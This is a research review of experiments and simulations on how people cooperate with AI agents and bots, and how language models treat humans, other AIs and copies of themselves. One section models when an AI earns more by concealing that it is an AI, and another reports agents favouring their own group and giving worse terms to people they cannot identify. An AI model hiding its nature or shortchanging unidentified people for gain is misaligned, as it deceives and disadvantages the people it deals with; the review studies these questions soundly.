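If all four members put in 20 hours, each earns 32 points, and if nobody puts in any, each earns 20. Someone who puts in 20 hours while another member puts in none earns nothing. If the others will each put in either 20 hours or none, putting in 20 earns more on average than putting in none only when the chance that all three put in 20 is more than 20/32, or 62.5%. If their choices are independent and equally likely, each of them has to be more than about 85% likely to put in 20. A little extra doubt about each member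 can therefore make putting in none the better choice.

Atella-Suri and Kube expected the two games to go in opposite directions. Someone who thinks AI gives shrewd, selfish advice should expect AI users to contribute less to the common pot. But the same shrewdness might help AI users see that everyone gains from full effort in the weakest-link game. In fact, both contributions and effort fell:

| Average | Nobody may use AI | Only others may use AI | Participant and others may use AI |
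|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed | 9.53 | 7.39 | 7.06 |
| Tokens expected from others | 7.79 | 7.28 | 6.39 |
| Tokens that others are thought to consider the proper minimum | 8.64 | 6.61 | 6.54 |
| Hours put in | 12.62 | 10.40 | 10.84 |
| Hours expected from others | 11.38 | 9.41 | 9.30 |
| Closeness felt to other members (1 to 11) | 6.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Contributions fell by about 22% and effort by about 18% relative to the first column. The paper's introduction reports these reductions as 29% and 21%, apparently because it divides by the lower figure in each case.

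The evidence that contributions and effort fell is fairly weak. The test for contributions was one-sided (p = 0.042), and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The p-value for effort is 0.031. If that test was also one-sided, as the paper's general rule implies, it was in the opposite direction to the researchers' prediction, and the two-sided value would be about 0.06. The same people played both games, so the second result does not independently confirm the first.

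Lower expectations seem to explain the fall in effort but not the fall in contributions. When Atella-Suri and Kube held participants' beliefs and sense of closeness constant, the gap in effort shrank from 2.2 hours to about 0.5, while the gap in contributions stayed at about 2.2 tokens. This fits the earlier evidence that distrust matters when players need to match each other's choices and explains less when they could gain by being selfish. The result is only suggestive, because participants stated their beliefs after making their decisions and may have adjusted those beliefs to match.

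Participants also said how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Most people in both conditions were conditional cooperators, who give more when others do (73% under the general ban and 80% when others might use AI). For each extra token in the others' average contribution, conditional cooperators gave 0.94 tokens more under the general ban and 0.80 more when others might use AI. The question specified what the others would give, so doubt about that amount cannot explain the difference. But the difference was not statistically significant in the full sample.

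Another possible explanation is resentment, because the second group had to follow a rule that others could ignore. The last column of the table is some evidence against this, since people who could use AI themselves contributed just as little and felt no closer to the others. But some of them may have taken an AI's advice, which could have lowered their contributions for a different reason. The closeness ratings are also hard to compare, because people in the two AI conditions rated only the members who were allowed to use AI.

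The advice that AI users received could have varied widely. Atella-Suri and Kube posed both games to two models, 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times and putting in no hours 81 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing everything 54 times and nothing 43 times, and it recommended the full 20 hours 95 times. Participants who feared that AI would make their teammates selfish would have been right about ChatGPT and largely wrong about Gemini.

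Another experiment suggests the effect is not universal. Atella-Suri and Kube describe work by Shen and colleagues (2025), in which one player in a trust game or prisoner's dilemma could consult a chatbot. Players without a chatbot saw partners who had one as more competitive and less warm, but overall cooperation did not change significantly.

### An auction that rewards bidding too much

Ferraz and Houf studied uncertainty in an auction in which both players pay their bids. The prize was 100 points, bids rose in steps of 5, and only the player who was behind could end the round. Suppose the bids stand at 100 and 95. The player on 95 can give up and lose 95 points, or bid 105 and lose only 5 if the other player then gives up. Bidding 105 is tempting even though it exceeds the prize. But the other player, now behind with 100 points committed, faces the same choice.

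The typical pair's closing price averaged 50 points, but 14% of pairs averaged more than the prize was worth. The payment rules may have encouraged this, because participants who finished with a negative balance lost their bonus but owed nothing. Someone whose balance was already far below zero could keep bidding at little or no real cost.

When participants knew nothing about their opponent and faced a person, the typical closing price was 56.2 points. The following estimates show how each label or opponent changed it, with everything else held fixed:

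| Change | Effect on the typical price, in points | 95% range or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Told that a human was or might be the opponent | +6.7 | 1.0 to 12.3 |
| Told that an AI trained to play optimally was or might be | −8.8 | −15.8 to −1.8 |
| Told that an AI trained to imitate humans was or might be | +0.3 | p = 0.93 |
| Told that "an AI" was or might be, with no description | −3.2 | p = 0.28 |
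| Actually faced the imitating AI | −9.3 | −17.0 to −1.7 |
| Actually faced the optimising AI | −9.3 | −15.6 to −3.0 |

The prize was 100 points, so these figures are also percentages of its value. The first four rows are label effects and the last two are conduct effects. The model adds the effects together, so the label effects can cancel out. The price it predicts for someone told that the opponent is equally likely to be a human or an optimising AI is only about 2 points below the price for someone told nothing.

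The plain "AI" label may still have an effect, because its p-value implies a range from about −9 to +3 points, which includes an effect as large as the optimising label's. The estimate for the human label has a different weakness. About 37% of the pairs who read that a human was possible came from a session in which everyone knew for certain that they faced a person. Ferraz and Houf ran that session first to collect training data for the AIs, so those participants may have differed slightly from later ones.

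The label could affect participants even if they did not believe they faced a human. Those who had known nothing about their opponent and had faced an AI guessed correctly about 87% of the time. This probably reflects general suspicion more than skill, because people who might have faced either, but actually faced a human, still guessed "AI" 76% of the time. Ferraz and Houf suggest that the human label counters a default expectation of facing a machine. But they asked participants only once, after all 30 rounds, so the answers cannot show what participants believed while they were bidding.

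The labels mainly changed how often people raised their own bid when they were already ahead. The typical participant did this about 0.6 more times per round after reading that the counterpart might be human, and about 0.7 fewer times after reading that it might be an optimising AI. Neither label clearly changed how often participants responded to being overtaken.

### Lower bids and lower cooperation

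Holding back in this auction usually helps the opponent, who can win for less, whereas holding back in a public goods game hurts the other players. Two players who cooperated perfectly would take turns winning with an opening bid of 5, and each would earn 1,425 points over 30 rounds. If one bids 50 and the other 45, they pay 95 points between them for a prize of 100, which leaves them only 5. Lower prices therefore leave the players with more points in total. The human label raised prices, so it made players compete harder.

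But a low price doesn't prove that the players are cooperating, because one of them may keep giving up early, expecting to lose. Ferraz and Houf therefore counted the pairs in which both players finished with positive earnings. The optimising label made this outcome 4.6 percentage points less likely (p = 0.035), even though it also lowered prices. Someone who treated low bids as cooperation would wrongly conclude that the label had helped.

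The opponent's conduct also had mixed effects. Facing either AI lowered prices, but both players came out ahead in only 5.1% of pairs with an AI, compared with 14.9% of human pairs. Both AIs had learned from the play of 206 human pairs. Both players finished ahead in only 28 of those pairs, so the training data contained few examples of a truce. An AI built to offer one might do much better.

### Why hidden delegation had no such effect

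The Bonn results seem to conflict with the hidden treatments of Dvorak and colleagues, in which people behaved as though their partner were human. Those participants are unlikely to have forgotten about ChatGPT. Before the games, they read detailed information about the model, saw examples of its output and answered questions about how it would be used. They also played every role themselves, with the option of delegating to ChatGPT.

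The difference may come from the studies' baselines. Atella-Suri and Kube compared people whose teammates might use AI with people in groups where nobody could. Dvorak and colleagues had no group without AI. They compared people who did not know whether their partner was human with people who knew their partner was human but were also answering questions about ChatGPT. If the presence of AI in an experiment makes everyone a little less cooperative, this comparison would not detect it. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* has a similar limitation, because comparing the groups that knew only that a partner might be a machine cannot show the effect of that warning.

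The games also differ. In Dvorak and colleagues' games, a player had one partner, who had the same access to ChatGPT. In the Bonn games, a player had three teammates, any of whom might be using AI. In the weakest-link game, one selfish teammate could ruin the project. Resentment at unequal rules may also have contributed.

The Bonn effect may also be small. Given the reported averages and their spread, contributions could have fallen by anywhere from about zero to 4.4 tokens. The hidden treatments involved far more people, and their results make a large drop unlikely in those particular games. Adding a group that never hears about AI to Dvorak and colleagues' design could settle the question.

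### What to disclose beyond "this is an AI"

The EU AI Act doesn't require disclosure where the AI is obvious, and it doesn't specify how companies should describe the AI. Ferraz and Houf found that descriptions could change behaviour even when most people already suspected a machine, so a notice can still have an effect when the AI is obvious. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, whether or not people had already suspected it.

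A useful notice would describe how the AI is likely to behave rather than what it was trained for. In the auction, both descriptions of the AIs' training were true, and people's bidding ended at about the same prices against either AI, but only the description of an AI trained to play optimally lowered bids. An accurate statement can therefore make people expect a difference they will hardly notice in practice.

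People also need to know whose interests the AI serves. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* varied this in a trust game by describing human and AI players either as a partner who "wants what's best for you" or as an opponent who "wants what's best for them". As the title indicates, seeming cold reduced trust in the AI agents. But a company cannot honestly tell customers that an AI bargaining against them wants what is best for them. It can at most name the person or firm the AI represents.

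People may treat an AI slightly better when it is described as a person's delegate. In the three-player bargaining game of Godazgar and colleagues, human-labelled players who faced one "human" and one "AI" initially offered the "AI" 0.93 points less than the "human" when the instructions called the AI players independent agents. The gap was 0.68 points when the instructions called them delegates. The researchers did not test whether the two gaps differed, and the effect on earnings was inconclusive.

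A notice should also be specific to the counterpart where possible. A general warning that some people may be using AI casts doubt on everyone, and the Bonn results suggest that people who aren't using it may then receive less cooperation. To reduce the uncertainty, Atella-Suri and Kube propose clear disclosure rules, equal access to AI, shared prompts or a common AI recommendation, but nobody has yet tested these measures in their games.

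Finally, a notice should explain which decisions the AI can make without a person's approval. "You are chatting with an AI" would have been useful to the buyer in Toronto, but it would have been more useful to know that the AI was answering for Matt Robb and that Robb had not agreed to the meeting.

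## Hidden and visible bots in networks

A warning that some people may be using AI can make people less cooperative with everyone in a group. In a network, labelling a bot can also affect people who never meet it, because each person has several neighbours, tends to copy or repay what they do, and may be able to cut some ties and form others. Suppose Ann gives less to a counterpart because she knows it is a bot. Ben sees only that Ann was ungenerous, so he gives less to her, and Carol, who never met the bot, then gives less to Ben.

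Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that hidden bots can change what a group achieves just by behaving differently from people. Visible bots can also change how people treat the bots and one another. The earlier experiments they review suggest that visibility can reduce the bots' benefit to cooperation. A few hidden bots that always cooperated could raise cooperation, but groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups of people. When people knew that bots were present but not which players they were, cooperation rose slightly, and only among the bots' direct neighbours.

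### Visible bots that rearrange ties

The most encouraging result for visible bots comes from an experiment in which the bots mainly changed who was connected to whom. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, recruited 1,024 people and put them in 64 networks of 16. At the start, each person was connected to four or five others on average. In each of 30 rounds, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or pay nothing. Players had to treat all their neighbours alike, so their earnings in a round were:

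cooperating: 10 × (neighbours who cooperate) − 5 × (all neighbours);

defecting: 10 × (neighbours who cooperate).

Someone with five neighbours, three of whom cooperate, earns 5 cents by cooperating and 30 by defecting. After dropping the two defectors, the same person would earn 15 cents by cooperating. Defecting would still earn 30 in that round, but cooperating would cost 15 cents instead of 25, and defectors lose the ties they profit from when others drop them.

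After each round, 5% of the pairs of people were chosen at random, and one member of each pair could cut an existing tie or create a missing one, knowing whether the other had just cooperated. In most versions of the experiment, each person also had one bot as a neighbour. The bots in the table below always cooperated and gave their human neighbours extra chances to change their ties to other people. Players could ignore these offers and did not know that bots were present.

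| What the bots offered | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| To make or cut a tie with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| To make a tie with a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| To cut a tie with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that simply cooperated, or that copied their neighbour's last move, did not stop the decline in cooperation. Offers to cut ties with defectors worked because they let cooperators cluster. Cooperators came to earn more than defectors only in these groups. Offers to connect with cooperators failed, probably because they also gave defectors more people to exploit.

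The rise in cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4% comes from eight groups (128 people) that happened to start with less cooperation than the others. The average starting rate across the main versions was 68.2%, so part of the rise may be a return to that average. The final rate was still 11 percentage points above the average and more than twice the final rate without bots.

Shirado and Christakis then ran eight more groups with the bots that offered to cut ties with defectors, but told players which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. Cooperation followed much the same course as with hidden bots, and the researchers conclude that awareness did not undermine the bots' effect. However, the article itself shows the comparison in a graph and gives no estimate of the difference. The starting cooperation rates varied between groups with a standard deviation of about 13 points. If the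 final rates varied as much, a comparison of eight groups with eight could easily miss a drop of ten points, which is about the size of the drop that the bot label caused in the 2019 prisoner's dilemma experiment.

The design also protected the bots from a machine penalty. Players could not withhold money from a bot without withholding it from all their human neighbours, and they could not cut their tie to the bot. The bot's offer concerned another person, whose defection the player could check, so accepting it required little trust in the bot. The result is therefore good evidence that people will use a visible bot's help in dealing with other people, but we can infer little from it about whether they will be generous to the bot.

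In eight more groups, Shirado and Christakis used a single bot with five ties. It moved away from defectors, offered cooperators the chance to drop defecting neighbours, and introduced people to more cooperators once all their neighbours cooperated. Cooperation again held up much better than without bots. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe this single bot as overt, but only the 16-bot version had a treatment in which the bots were visible. Shirado and Christakis did not test whether a single bot would keep this much influence once people knew it was a bot.

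An earlier experiment also compared hidden and visible bots, in a game where nobody could gain at another player's expense. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, asked groups to choose colours so that no two neighbours matched, and paid everyone more for finishing sooner. Groups of 20 people took a median of 232 seconds. Groups of 17 people and three well-connected bots, which sometimes chose a colour at random, took 103 seconds when the bots were hidden. In another 20 groups, players could see which neighbours were bots, and the supplement to the 2017 paper gives their time as 153 seconds. (It calls the last two figures means, but 103 is the median of the individual times it lists.)

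The difference between hidden and visible bots was not significant (p = 0.435), so the researchers conclude the bots helped either way. But if the 50-second gap is real, visibility removed about two fifths of the bots' benefit. Two players' comments suggest why the label might matter even without a conflict of interest. One tried to work mainly with the people, assuming the bots knew what they were doing. The other kept changing colours to help the bots solve conflicts elsewhere.

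### When people have to help the bot

Making bots visible did clearer harm when people decided how much to give to a particular bot. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, studied how people help those who have helped others. They placed 2,192 people in rings of four players. Each player had 10 tokens a round and could give some to the next player in the ring, to whom they were worth twice as much. Before giving, each player learned how much the recipient had just given to someone else.

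Every ring had two people and two bots. In half of the rings, players could see who was a bot. In the other half, the researchers falsely told players that everyone was human. The bots behaved the same way in both, giving a recipient exactly what that recipient had given, so the comparison isolates the effect of labeling the bots.

People who knew about the bots gave 0.54 tokens less on average. Combining the estimates for each position in the ring shows that the drop came from people whose recipient was a known bot. They gave about 0.7 tokens less than people in the rings where everyone seemed human, while those whose recipient was the other person gave almost the same amount. Knowing that a bot would later decide how much to give them made no clear difference to how much people gave.

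The lower giving then spread. For each token less that a recipient had given, people gave that recipient 0.38 tokens less and bots gave one token less. If a person gives a bot 0.7 tokens less than usual, the player who gives to that person will give about 0.3 tokens less if human and 0.7 less if a bot. The estimate of 0.54 leaves out these later losses because it compares decisions in which the recipient had given the same amount, so the total drop may have been larger. Part of that drop would be due to the bots' programming, though, since a bot that always gave generously would not have passed the losses on.

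Harrell and Traeger also asked players about their reasons halfway through a round, after they had seen what the recipient gave but before they made their own decision. People cared about their own reputation just as much when they knew bots were present. But they thought a bot deserved help less than a person who had given the same amount. This belief accounted for roughly half of the extra drop in giving to known bots, although the researchers only measured the belief and did not vary it, so it may not be the cause.

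### Less credit for helping a bot

A second experiment, which involved no deception, shows more directly how a label can affect dealings between two people. Harrell and Traeger gave 1,985 participants a series of single decisions about whether to keep a token or give it to someone, for whom it would be worth two. In some decisions, they first learned whether that person had given a token to a human or a bot:

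| What the person had done | Share of participants who then gave them a token |
|---|---|
| Gave to a person | 68% |
| Gave to a bot | 63% |
| Did not give to a person | 16% |
| Did not give to a bot | 22% |

People got less credit for helping a bot and less blame for refusing. Giving to a person raised the chance of being helped afterwards by 52 percentage points, compared with 41 for giving to a bot. Helping cost one token and being helped was worth two, so the expected reward was 1.04 tokens for helping a person and 0.82 for helping a bot. Someone who cared only about money would therefore roughly break even by helping a person and lose money by helping a bot.

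The people whom others judged in this way may have had nothing against bots. If an audience gives them little credit for treating an AI well, they have a reason to treat it badly. People still gave more, to bots as well as to other people, when someone who could reward the giver would learn about it, and it made no difference whether that observer was a person or a bot.

The 2023 experiments in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* had similar results. As Harrell and Traeger summarise them, people were less willing to punish someone who refused to share with a bot than someone who refused to share with a person. Telling people how widely others agreed about helping narrowed the difference in how much trust people earned by being generous. A platform might therefore reduce this difference by publicising such a norm, without hiding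 which accounts are bots.

The two sets of experiments do not contradict each other. People could not single out the bots in Shirado and Christakis's networks or in the earlier public goods groups, but some people in Harrell and Traeger's rings had a bot as their only recipient.

Players in the rings could not change their ties. Harrell and Traeger suggest that in an open network people might avoid bots and reward others for doing the same, leaving the bots to deal with one another. But people might seek out bots that were generous, as players did in the trust game when they learned to choose labelled bots over human partners.

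### A simulation of fairness that spreads by copying

Experiments last less than an hour, so they cannot show how a whole population's habits change. Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, explored this with equations and computer simulations. The "humans" in the model are simple programs that copy others who earn more, and the AI agents are meant to make them fairer. Everyone meets everyone else, so habits do not spread along particular ties.

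Players split a pot of 1 in the ultimatum game. Each human makes the same offer *p* to every responder and accepts any offer of at least *q*. Without AI agents, *p* and *q* both fall towards zero, because a proposer who offers slightly less than others keeps more, and a responder who demands less loses fewer deals.

The AI agents have the opposite effect. As responders, they accept an offer *p* with probability f(p), which rises steeply around a chosen level. As proposers, they estimate each human's demand and offer that amount, so humans who demand more get more. The estimate is high enough with probability *α*, and if it is too low, the human rejects the offer.

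The probability that a human knows the counterpart is artificial is *β*, which Cimpeanu and Stewart call the AI's honesty. A human who knows may change their offer from *p* to p′ and their demand from *q* to q′. The AI may also guess better when it is open about what it is, which changes *α* to α′. A human's expected earnings from meeting an AI once in each role are then:

v = (1 − β) × [(1 − p) × f(p) + α × q] + β × [(1 − p′) × f(p′) + α′ × q′].

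The first bracket applies when the human does not know, and the second when the human does. Each bracket adds what the human keeps as proposer, if the AI accepts, to what the human receives as responder, if the AI guesses high enough. A human's overall earnings are

W = (1 − γ) × w + γ × v,

where *w* is what they earn on average from other humans and *γ* is the share of their encounters that are with AI agents. From time to time, one human compares *W* with another's and is more likely to copy the other's offer and demand if the other earns more. Occasionally someone tries a slightly different strategy.

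### Success, failure and an unintended result

Cimpeanu and Stewart worked out that this process can end in three ways when humans never know that they are facing an AI (β = 0). The table applies their equations to an example in which one encounter in ten is with an AI, the AI's guesses are always high enough, and its chance of accepting an offer rises steeply around a quarter of the pot (a slope parameter of 100).

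| Outcome | Offer | Demand | Deals between humans | Average earnings (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.27 | 0.27 | All succeed | 0.99 |
| Failure | 0 | 0 | All succeed | 0.90 |
| Fairness only towards AI | 0.29 | 0.50 | All fail | 0.12 |

In the successful outcome, humans make the higher offers that the AI agents reward, and they make them to one another too. This happens at the offer *r* where

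(1 − r) × (slope of f at r) = f(r) + (1 − γ)/γ.

The left side is what a proposer gains because the AI is more likely to accept a slightly larger offer. The right side is the cost of offering more. With one AI encounter in ten, (1 − γ)/γ is 9, since there are nine human responders for every AI, and all of them would have accepted the smaller offer. The AI's chance of accepting must therefore rise very steeply to make generosity worthwhile. With these numbers, it has to rise from about 12% for an offer of 0.21 to 88% for 0.29.

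A sharp rule also makes it hard to move away from low offers. If everyone offers nothing, a slightly larger offer is still far below what the AI accepts, so nobody learns that offering more could earn them more. Even when the rule works, offers are only relatively fair, because a fair offer in this example is just over a quarter of the pot.

In the unintended outcome, which is much worse than failure, humans offer 0.29, which the AI agents nearly always accept, but demand half, which the AI agents always give them. Offers between humans therefore always fail. Nobody can fix this with a small change, because offering or demanding slightly less still produces no deals with other humans and loses money with the AI. Cimpeanu and Stewart describe these humans as fair towards AI and selfish towards each other, but the humans do not know which counterparts are AI and treat them all the same. The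 outcomes differ because only the AI agents give in to high demands.

In the simulations, a large range of starting habits led to each of the three outcomes. The unintended outcome disappeared when the AI agents insisted on about half the pot, and an even split became the fair outcome. Another remedy might be an AI that does not adapt its offers to what people demand. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) models "Samaritan" agents that always offer and expect the same fair share, so people would gain nothing by demanding more.

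Who is connected to whom can matter in a simulation too. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, placed bots at random in a network where simulated people copy successful neighbours. In one example, each player has four neighbours, and a player who helps gives up about 29% of what the other gains. By their formula, cooperation becomes the more common choice in the long run once bots that reward cooperators make up about 5% of the network. Bots that do nothing also promote cooperation, by keeping cooperators and defectors apart, but they have to make up about 17% of the network to have the same effect. Cooperation peaks when 40% to 50% of the players are bots and then falls, because too many bots also keep cooperators apart.

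The simulated bots have no labels, so the simulation does not test whether they would work equally well when visible. A bot that helps just by separating people might, as the tie-cutting bots seemed to with real people.

### When an AI can afford to be honest

Cimpeanu and Stewart's three outcomes say nothing about disclosure, since nobody in them ever learns that a counterpart is an AI. They studied honesty separately, by taking one human's offer and demand as given and asking which value of *β* earns the AI the most. The AI's expected earnings are

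(1 − β) × [p × f(p) + α × (1 − q)] + β × [p′ × f(p′) + α′ × (1 − q′)].

These earnings are linear in *β*, so the AI does best by either always being honest about what it is or always hiding it. It earns more by being honest when the second bracket is larger than the first. If people offer less to a known AI, honesty lowers its earnings, but it may recover some of the loss if people reveal more about what they want when they know they are dealing with an AI.

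The next table works this out for a pot of 100 points, using values from the paper. People normally offer and demand 40 points, their demand stays the same, and honesty prevents a tenth of the AI's guesses that would have been too low. The AI's acceptance rule is also much more gradual here than in the earlier example. The entries show how many points the AI gains or loses by being honest:

| Change in people's offers to a known AI | AI guesses high enough 20% of the time | 50% of the time | 90% of the time |
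|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.8 | +3.0 | +0.6 |
| 5% lower | +2.0 | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| 10% lower | −0.9 | −2.7 | −5.1 |

An AI that already guesses well learns little by disclosing that it is an AI, so it has more reason to hide it. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT, disclosure lowered ultimatum offers by about 6%, which would leave an AI that guesses right half the time close to indifferent between disclosing and hiding. In the three-player bargaining game, opening offers to players labelled AI were more than a quarter lower, a loss far larger than better guesses could make up for in this example.

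The table leaves out changes in what people demand, and these can reverse the pattern. Depending on how offers and demands change, honesty may benefit every AI, none, only those that guess badly, or only those that guess well. Cimpeanu and Stewart say that honesty always helps when people both offer and demand more, but by their own equation it doesn't if demands rise a lot and offers barely rise.

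The model's results also depend heavily on the assumption that honesty improves the AI's guesses. Without it, an AI would always do better by hiding that it is an AI if people who knew would offer it less and demand no less. The model includes no measurement of how much more people reveal to an AI that identifies itself. The AI's earnings also don't measure the public interest, because an AI that earns less by being honest may still leave the people it deals with better off.

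### Why hiding helps more in the donation game

Cimpeanu and Stewart then turned to the repeated donation game, in which each player can give up an amount *C* in each round to give the other a larger benefit *B*. The human in this version keeps playing only if they get at least a share *q* of what the two players earn together. The AI's goal is to meet this condition while getting at least half of the total itself. Its strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the previous round.

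Only about one random strategy in 10,000 meets both conditions when the benefit is 1.5 times the cost and the human demands 40% of the total. Cimpeanu and Stewart found that disclosure usually makes suitable strategies rarer, because people may demand a larger share from a known AI or get less out of cooperating with it. Disclosure makes them more common only if people become more tolerant of unequal splits or cooperate more productively.

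This is weaker evidence that disclosure lowers cooperation than it seems. An AI would not have to pick strategies at random, and a program can test 10,000 of them quickly. The calculation also assumes that the AI knows exactly what the human will accept, whether or not the AI is honest, which removes the main advantage that honesty had in the ultimatum game. And these AI agents keep to one strategy, whereas agents that learn can change how they play once they know whether an opponent is human or AI.

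## How AI agents act when they know who they face

The learning bot in the 2019 prisoner's dilemma experiment came to predict less cooperation from people who knew it was a bot, but its only information about them was their moves. Newer experiments give the AI direct information about its counterpart. In one, researchers trained small agents that could tell individual opponents apart. In others, researchers told a language model that it was facing a person, another AI or a copy of itself.

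### Learning agents that recognise each other

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, had 32 agents learn the prisoner's dilemma by playing one another. The agents learned by reinforcement, so they came to favour moves that had earned them more. In each round, every agent looked at the recent moves of the other 31, chose one as a partner and then decided whether to cooperate. In half of the settings, the agents also saw a five-digit binary code identifying each candidate.

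Without the codes, mutual cooperation ended at similar levels whether agents saw an opponent's last move or its last five or ten. With the codes, both players cooperated in fewer than 30% of games when agents saw one past move, but in more than 50% when they saw five or ten.

Suppose an agent that usually defects sees that a candidate cooperated last time. It cannot tell from that one move whether the candidate is a cooperator, which always cooperates, or a retaliator, which copies its opponent's last move. The defector therefore often picks retaliators, earns little from them and gradually learns to cooperate.

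Codes let a defector learn that a particular agent, such as number 13, never retaliates. The defector only has to learn this about one agent, because other agents avoid known defectors and it mostly plays the partner it has picked. Cooperative agents are popular, so several defectors may pick the same one in a single round, and that agent has to learn to retaliate against each of them separately. Defectors therefore learn to exploit faster than their victims learn to defend themselves.

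Longer records weaken this advantage because agents can recognise a defector by its moves. A victim then applies what it learned from one defector to any other with a similar record. The code also makes up a smaller share of an agent's inputs, falling from five of seven when the record holds one past move to five of 25 when it holds ten.

Son and colleagues inferred this explanation from which agents chose whom, and did not test it separately. They found no significant effect of the codes with longer records, but they had only 20 runs per setting, so they may have missed a moderate effect. In the groups without codes, longer records slowed the spread of cooperation, because defectors could use the records to tell cooperators from retaliators.

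*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that language models can cooperate less when they remember more rounds of a game, but the effect can be erratic. When Llama 4 Scout played one of the games without writing out its reasoning, it cooperated 1% of the time with a history of two rounds, 99% with three, and never with five.

Unlike these codes, a "human" or "AI" label applies to many counterparts. A defector could not use it to find one easy victim, and an agent that learned to retaliate against one "AI" would retaliate against all of them, including the cooperative ones. The unequal burden of learning therefore probably doesn't apply to these labels. But if people as a group were easier to exploit than AIs, a learning agent could discover this faster with labels. Identity had a weaker effect when agents saw more of an opponent's conduct, and this finding seems more likely to apply to labels,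 though Son and colleagues leave group identities to future research.

### What language models expect of people and of other AIs

Language models start with expectations learned from human writing. There is little direct evidence on how these expectations affect their cooperation with people, other AIs and copies of themselves. The only experiment covered here that compared all three kinds of counterpart used a guessing game in which players could not cooperate or defect.

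In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) gave 28 models a game in which the guess closest to two thirds of the average guess wins. The instructions differed only in whether the model was playing "against humans", "against other AI models" or "against AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times.

Among 21 of the models, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs. The average drop was 2.6 times its standard deviation across models. Describing the other AIs as "like you" lowered the average by only about one more point. These figures overstate the effect because Kim calculated them only for models that guessed significantly lower against AIs. Across all 28 models, the median guesses averaged 20.2 against humans, 7.8 against other AIs and 7.3 against AIs like the model itself.

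The students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's version of the game also chose lower numbers against AI, so some people, like many models, treat AI as more rational than humans. Kim interprets the models' guesses as a sign of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that their training data included discussions of this famous game, in which people often guess 22 or 33. The older GPT-3.5 typically guessed 50 against everyone. The newest models in the experiment, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

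Text about people can also change how much a model trusts them. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on about 12,000 synthetic documents each. The documents described the same tasks, but in one set people mostly used AI assistants to help others and in another they mostly used them to exploit others. The models then played a trust game with $10 to send. After they had seen a record of ten past exchanges, they sent these average amounts:

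| Record | Counterpart | Trained on helpful users | Trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | A person | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| Generous | A user of an AI assistant | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Generous | A random device | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Exploitative | A person | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Exploitative | A random device | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The documents about exploitation made the model distrust people, most of all users of AI assistants, without making it avoid risk in general. But the returns it expected don't explain the whole difference in how much the two versions of the model sent. Both expected about $15 back if they sent the full $10 to an AI user with a generous record, yet one sent less than half as much as the other.

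The same documents also made a second model, OLMo, send less to a stranger. It sent $1.1, compared with $3.4 after training on documents about helpful users. Other results did not repeat in OLMo, including the reversal with the exploitative device. The synthetic documents were much more one-sided than most writing about AI users. Kumar and colleagues have therefore shown that text can create such distrust, but not how much of it the models people use already have.

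### Restraint towards people

A model may also treat people better because it was trained to. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, put 64 language-model agents in two groups and had them divide points between two recipients, so that giving more to one meant giving less to the other. The agents favoured their own group when the other group also consisted of agents, even though the groups were arbitrary. When the instructions described the other group as human, this favouritism was no longer statistically detectable.

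The researchers attribute the change to a learned norm that protects people. This is plausible, but they did not compare versions of a model with and without training in consideration for people, and a model could also learn such a norm from ordinary text. Wang and colleagues add that the restraint can fail when an agent is unsure whether the other party is human. If so, an AI that would treat people fairly after identifying them as human might give them worse terms when it cannot identify them.

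### Cooperation with a copy

Recent language models usually defect in one-shot social dilemmas when they know nothing about the other player. *CoopEval* (2026) found that modern models most often defected 100% of the time. This pattern may not hold for every model and set of instructions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models and found that cooperation varied between developers and between generations.

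Telling AI agents that the other player makes decisions similarly can lead them to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. When similarity was not mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, switched to full cooperation when the stated similarity was between 60% and 80%.

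In this prisoner's dilemma, both players earned 2 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the other nothing. Some models treated the similarity *s* as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that it would otherwise defect. The expected payoffs are then:

cooperate: 2 × s + 0 × (1 − s) = 2s;

defect: 1.

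Cooperation yields a better outcome than defection once the similarity *s* is above 50%. This reasoning is controversial because one player's choice does not cause the other's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat its opponent as a separate decision-maker and defected even at 100% similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at higher levels, though its exact pattern is uncertain because each decision was sampled only ten times.

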